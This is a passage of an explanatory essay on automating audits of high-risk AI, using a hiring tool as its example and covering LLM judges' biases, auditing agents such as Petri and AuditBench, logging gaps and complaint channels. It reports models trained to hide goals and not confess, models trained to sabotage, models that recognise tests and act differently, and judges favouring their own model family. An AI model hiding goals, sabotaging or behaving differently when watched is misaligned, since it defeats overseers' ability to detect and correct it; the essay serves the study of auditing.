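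An AI judge can be consistent without being accurate. Two of the 21 judges gave almost identical verdicts when they repeated the test, but they favoured answers in a particular position. The worse one, Qwen 3 8B, chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders. A firm that checked only this judge's consistency would have rated it excellent. The best judges had almost no position bias, and all 21 showed little of the preference for long answers that researchers reported in 2023.

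Another bias matters more for hiring. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) cites research on 2,245 profiles in 24 occupations, in which language models favoured job applications written by a model from their own family, regardless of quality. The measured bias ranged from 67% to 82%. If the retailer's tool and its AI auditor belonged to the same family, both might favour the same applications, and the audit would confirm the tool's mistake.

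Marino and colleagues also tested ten models as judges of legal compliance on the same 120 extracts that the experts rated. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median rating on all but seven extracts. The weakest, o3 mini, gave a higher rating than the experts on 54.2% of the extracts and a lower one on only 1.7%. Overrating is the worse error in an audit, because a system that wrongly passes doesn't get the second look that a wrongly failed one does. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh made it less lenient but less accurate.

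These models, which date from 2025 or earlier, assessed only documents, all of them fictional. Newer models would probably do better, but a well-written description of human oversight doesn't show that recruiters exercise any.

Where people can write a requirement as an exact rule, limiting the model's role may be better. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) tested ways to find rule violations in logs of AI agents' actions. In the most accurate method, a language model labelled the events in the log, and a formal procedure checked whether their order broke a rule. Small models used this way beat large models that judged the logs themselves. For the hiring tool, a suitable rule would be that no rejection goes out until a recruiter has opened the application.

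### Agents that investigate

An auditing agent chooses what to test, unlike a judge, which marks what it is given. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported trials of three such agents on models in which researchers had planted faults. According to the paper, the first agent uncovered a model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts, because it tended to fixate on its early ideas. Pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42%. Anthropic had used the same test while developing the agent, so both figures may be too high.

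The second agent wrote tests for faults that researchers named, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the fault from models without it. The third held hundreds of conversations with each model, looking for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

Anthropic released the auditing tool Petri in October 2025. One model holds conversations with the model under test, another scores them, and people review the worst. Anthropic first tried it on 14 leading models with 111 starting instructions, and has since used it to assess every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Anthropic acknowledged that the scoring models often share a base with the models under test and may have inherited biases (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

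The most detailed trial is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which used 56 versions of one language model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and was trained not to confess to it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. For the versions that were hardest to audit, the average across all tools was 22.2%.

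These success rates give little information about false findings. Each run ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right, so a successful run could include nine wrong answers. Repeating the audit makes detection more likely but also produces more guesses to check. On one version, the agent with ordinary chat detected a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. At that rate, another 16 runs would have about a 64% chance of finding it at least once, and someone would have to sort through 160 guesses.

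Extra evidence sometimes lowered the agent's success rate. The rate fell to 30.9% when the agent could read summaries from Petri, because it pursued the suspicions in them and explored less on its own. A technique meant to make the models more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%, because the models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

A small trial with a human in charge went better. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Two harmless models provide only weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, and the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide.

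All these trials used planted faults, which may be easier or harder to find than real ones. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that some models recognise tests or behave differently depending on who they think is asking. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

Agents do well when the evidence is in files they can read. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), an automated audit of a set of test questions for AI found 17 to 20 of the 24 defects that experts had identified, depending on which model judged whether two descriptions matched. Agents can also be cheap. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) used them to check data brokers' web pages for designs that mislead or obstruct people requesting their personal data. The agents completed 81% of the request procedures,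 at about $0.52 per broker. The paper recommends using agents to sort cases and leaving borderline ones to people.

Most of the records searched when investigating an alarm will have nothing to do with its cause. *LEGION* (2026) tested agents on a similar problem, in which they had to find traces of a cyberattack in noisy records with a limited number of queries. The agents recovered much of the evidence, but they missed relevant events and reported spurious ones.

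*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) proposes having conventional software produce the evidence, a language model draft findings from records it can't alter, and a human sign off the findings. People tend to accept automated conclusions too readily, so the paper recommends that the reviewer read the cited records instead of the model's summary. This takes longer, but a signature provides little assurance if the reviewer has read only the summary.

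*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) points out that an audit may find fewer faults because the auditing agent changed, not because the system improved. If an agent finds twelve faults in the hiring tool in January and five in June, the tool may be better, or the agent's provider may have replaced the model behind it. The retailer could tell the difference by running the agent on a fixed set of known faults at each audit. Replacing the agent's model should also trigger an audit of the agent.

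The sixth premise therefore holds for repeated checks against criteria people have already settled and for much of the searching and sorting, but not for the whole audit of a high-risk system. Stronger agents will probably find more faults and raise fewer false leads than the ones in these trials. But when three lawyers disagree about what a rule requires, someone with authority still has to choose an interpretation and take responsibility for it.

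### Missing records, access and auditors

Neither a person nor an agent can examine information that nobody recorded. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) studied 85 public software projects that showed some concern for responsible AI. The projects' code used specialised responsible-AI libraries in 5,733 places, of which 89.3% concerned privacy and only 2.1% fairness. The projects didn't routinely log measures of fairness, privacy or explainability.

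The missing logs would be a serious problem for a triggered audit, which often has to reconstruct past decisions. If an applicant complains in June about a rejection in March, and the provider has kept neither the March model nor its scores, the auditor can only test the June model and guess how the March model behaved. However, public projects may differ from regulated products, and counting lines of code is a crude way to measure concern.

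Using several vendors makes the records harder to combine. The hiring tool might use one firm's software to read CVs, another firm's language model to score them and a third firm's database to store the results. In the two projects that Waltersdorfer and colleagues studied, components used three programming languages and stored records in at least four formats. Someone has to match each applicant's records before software can trace a decision from start to finish.

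Automated audits can also fail to establish the quality of training data from outside vendors. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), developers often see documentation as slow and optional, and vendors' datasets may contain labelling errors that poor documentation hides. There is no common standard for measuring the quality of such data, so an automated check has no agreed benchmark to compare it with.

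Auditors may also lack access to the model. In the trial by Sheshadri and colleagues, the tools that read a model's internal workings did worse than the best tools that only controlled its prompts, which suggests an auditor can do a lot without the weights. However, the best tools relied on kinds of prompting that a provider can refuse to allow, such as writing the start of the model's reply.

Documents alone may not be enough for an audit. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving none. He says auditors mainly need access to people. An AI agent could read them all, which partly answers his objection, but it wouldn't find what staff never wrote down, such as the unlogged choices in the industrial audit by Benbouzid and colleagues. However,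 auditors who work alongside staff every day may become reluctant to criticise them.

Qualified auditors are scarce. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Marino and colleagues could not find enough people who knew the AI Act and were willing to rate documents at length, so they had to accept people with more general legal training. Automation can relieve auditors of routine checks, but some of the same people must approve the metrics, test the AI judges and review the findings.

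### Complaints and serious incidents

Suppose the hiring tool's provider adds a recorded interview, and the software gives low scores to applicants who stammer. The retailer doesn't record who stammers, so no metric shows the problem, but a rejected applicant who writes to the retailer can reveal it. Complaints can expose harms that nobody foresaw, and while a metric needs a sample, one well-documented case can be enough to establish a fault.

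Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules. These incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could qualify. Providers will have two to fifteen days to report, depending on the type of incident, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The European Commission wants the reports to reveal risks early and allow quick action. A report also gives an authority a reason to start an audit.

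The Commission expected this duty to apply from August 2026. Lawmakers have since postponed the high-risk rules, until December 2027 for hiring systems, so there is no useful record yet of what providers report.

Complaints and incident reports will probably both undercount harms. A rejected applicant usually sees only the rejection, and may not know that software scored the application or that similar people got the same result. The provider can't report an incident it doesn't know about, and it has little reason to look hard for a link between its tool and a harm.

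Complaints tend to reveal a fault sooner when it affects more people. If a faulty retraining wrongly rejects 200 suitable applicants a month, and one in a hundred of them complains, the retailer has about an 87% chance of receiving at least one complaint in the first month. In a small chain where the fault affects five applicants a month, the chance is about 5%, and the first complaint would take around 20 months on average, so a yearly audit that tested for the fault would find it sooner.

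A firm that waits for several complaints before acting lengthens the delay. At two complaints a month, a threshold of ten would take five months to reach. Auditing after every complaint would be expensive because some complaints are about correct rejections, so an inexpensive first check is useful here too. A person should make that check, since an automated reply that sorts complaints by known types of fault could discard those that describe a new one.

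Complaints are also a poor measure of how common a harm is. People who know their rights and have time to write will complain more than others, and the worst-affected group may complain least. After the complaint about the recorded interview, an auditor would have to look for other applicants who stammer, or test the software with sample recordings, to find out how many people the software had affected.

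Providers and deployers can make complaints more informative by telling applicants that software scored them and that they can object, and where. They can also test the complaint channel, as the Comptroller's staff did with New York's hotline. A retailer could submit a few invented complaints each year and check that they reach someone with the power to order an audit.
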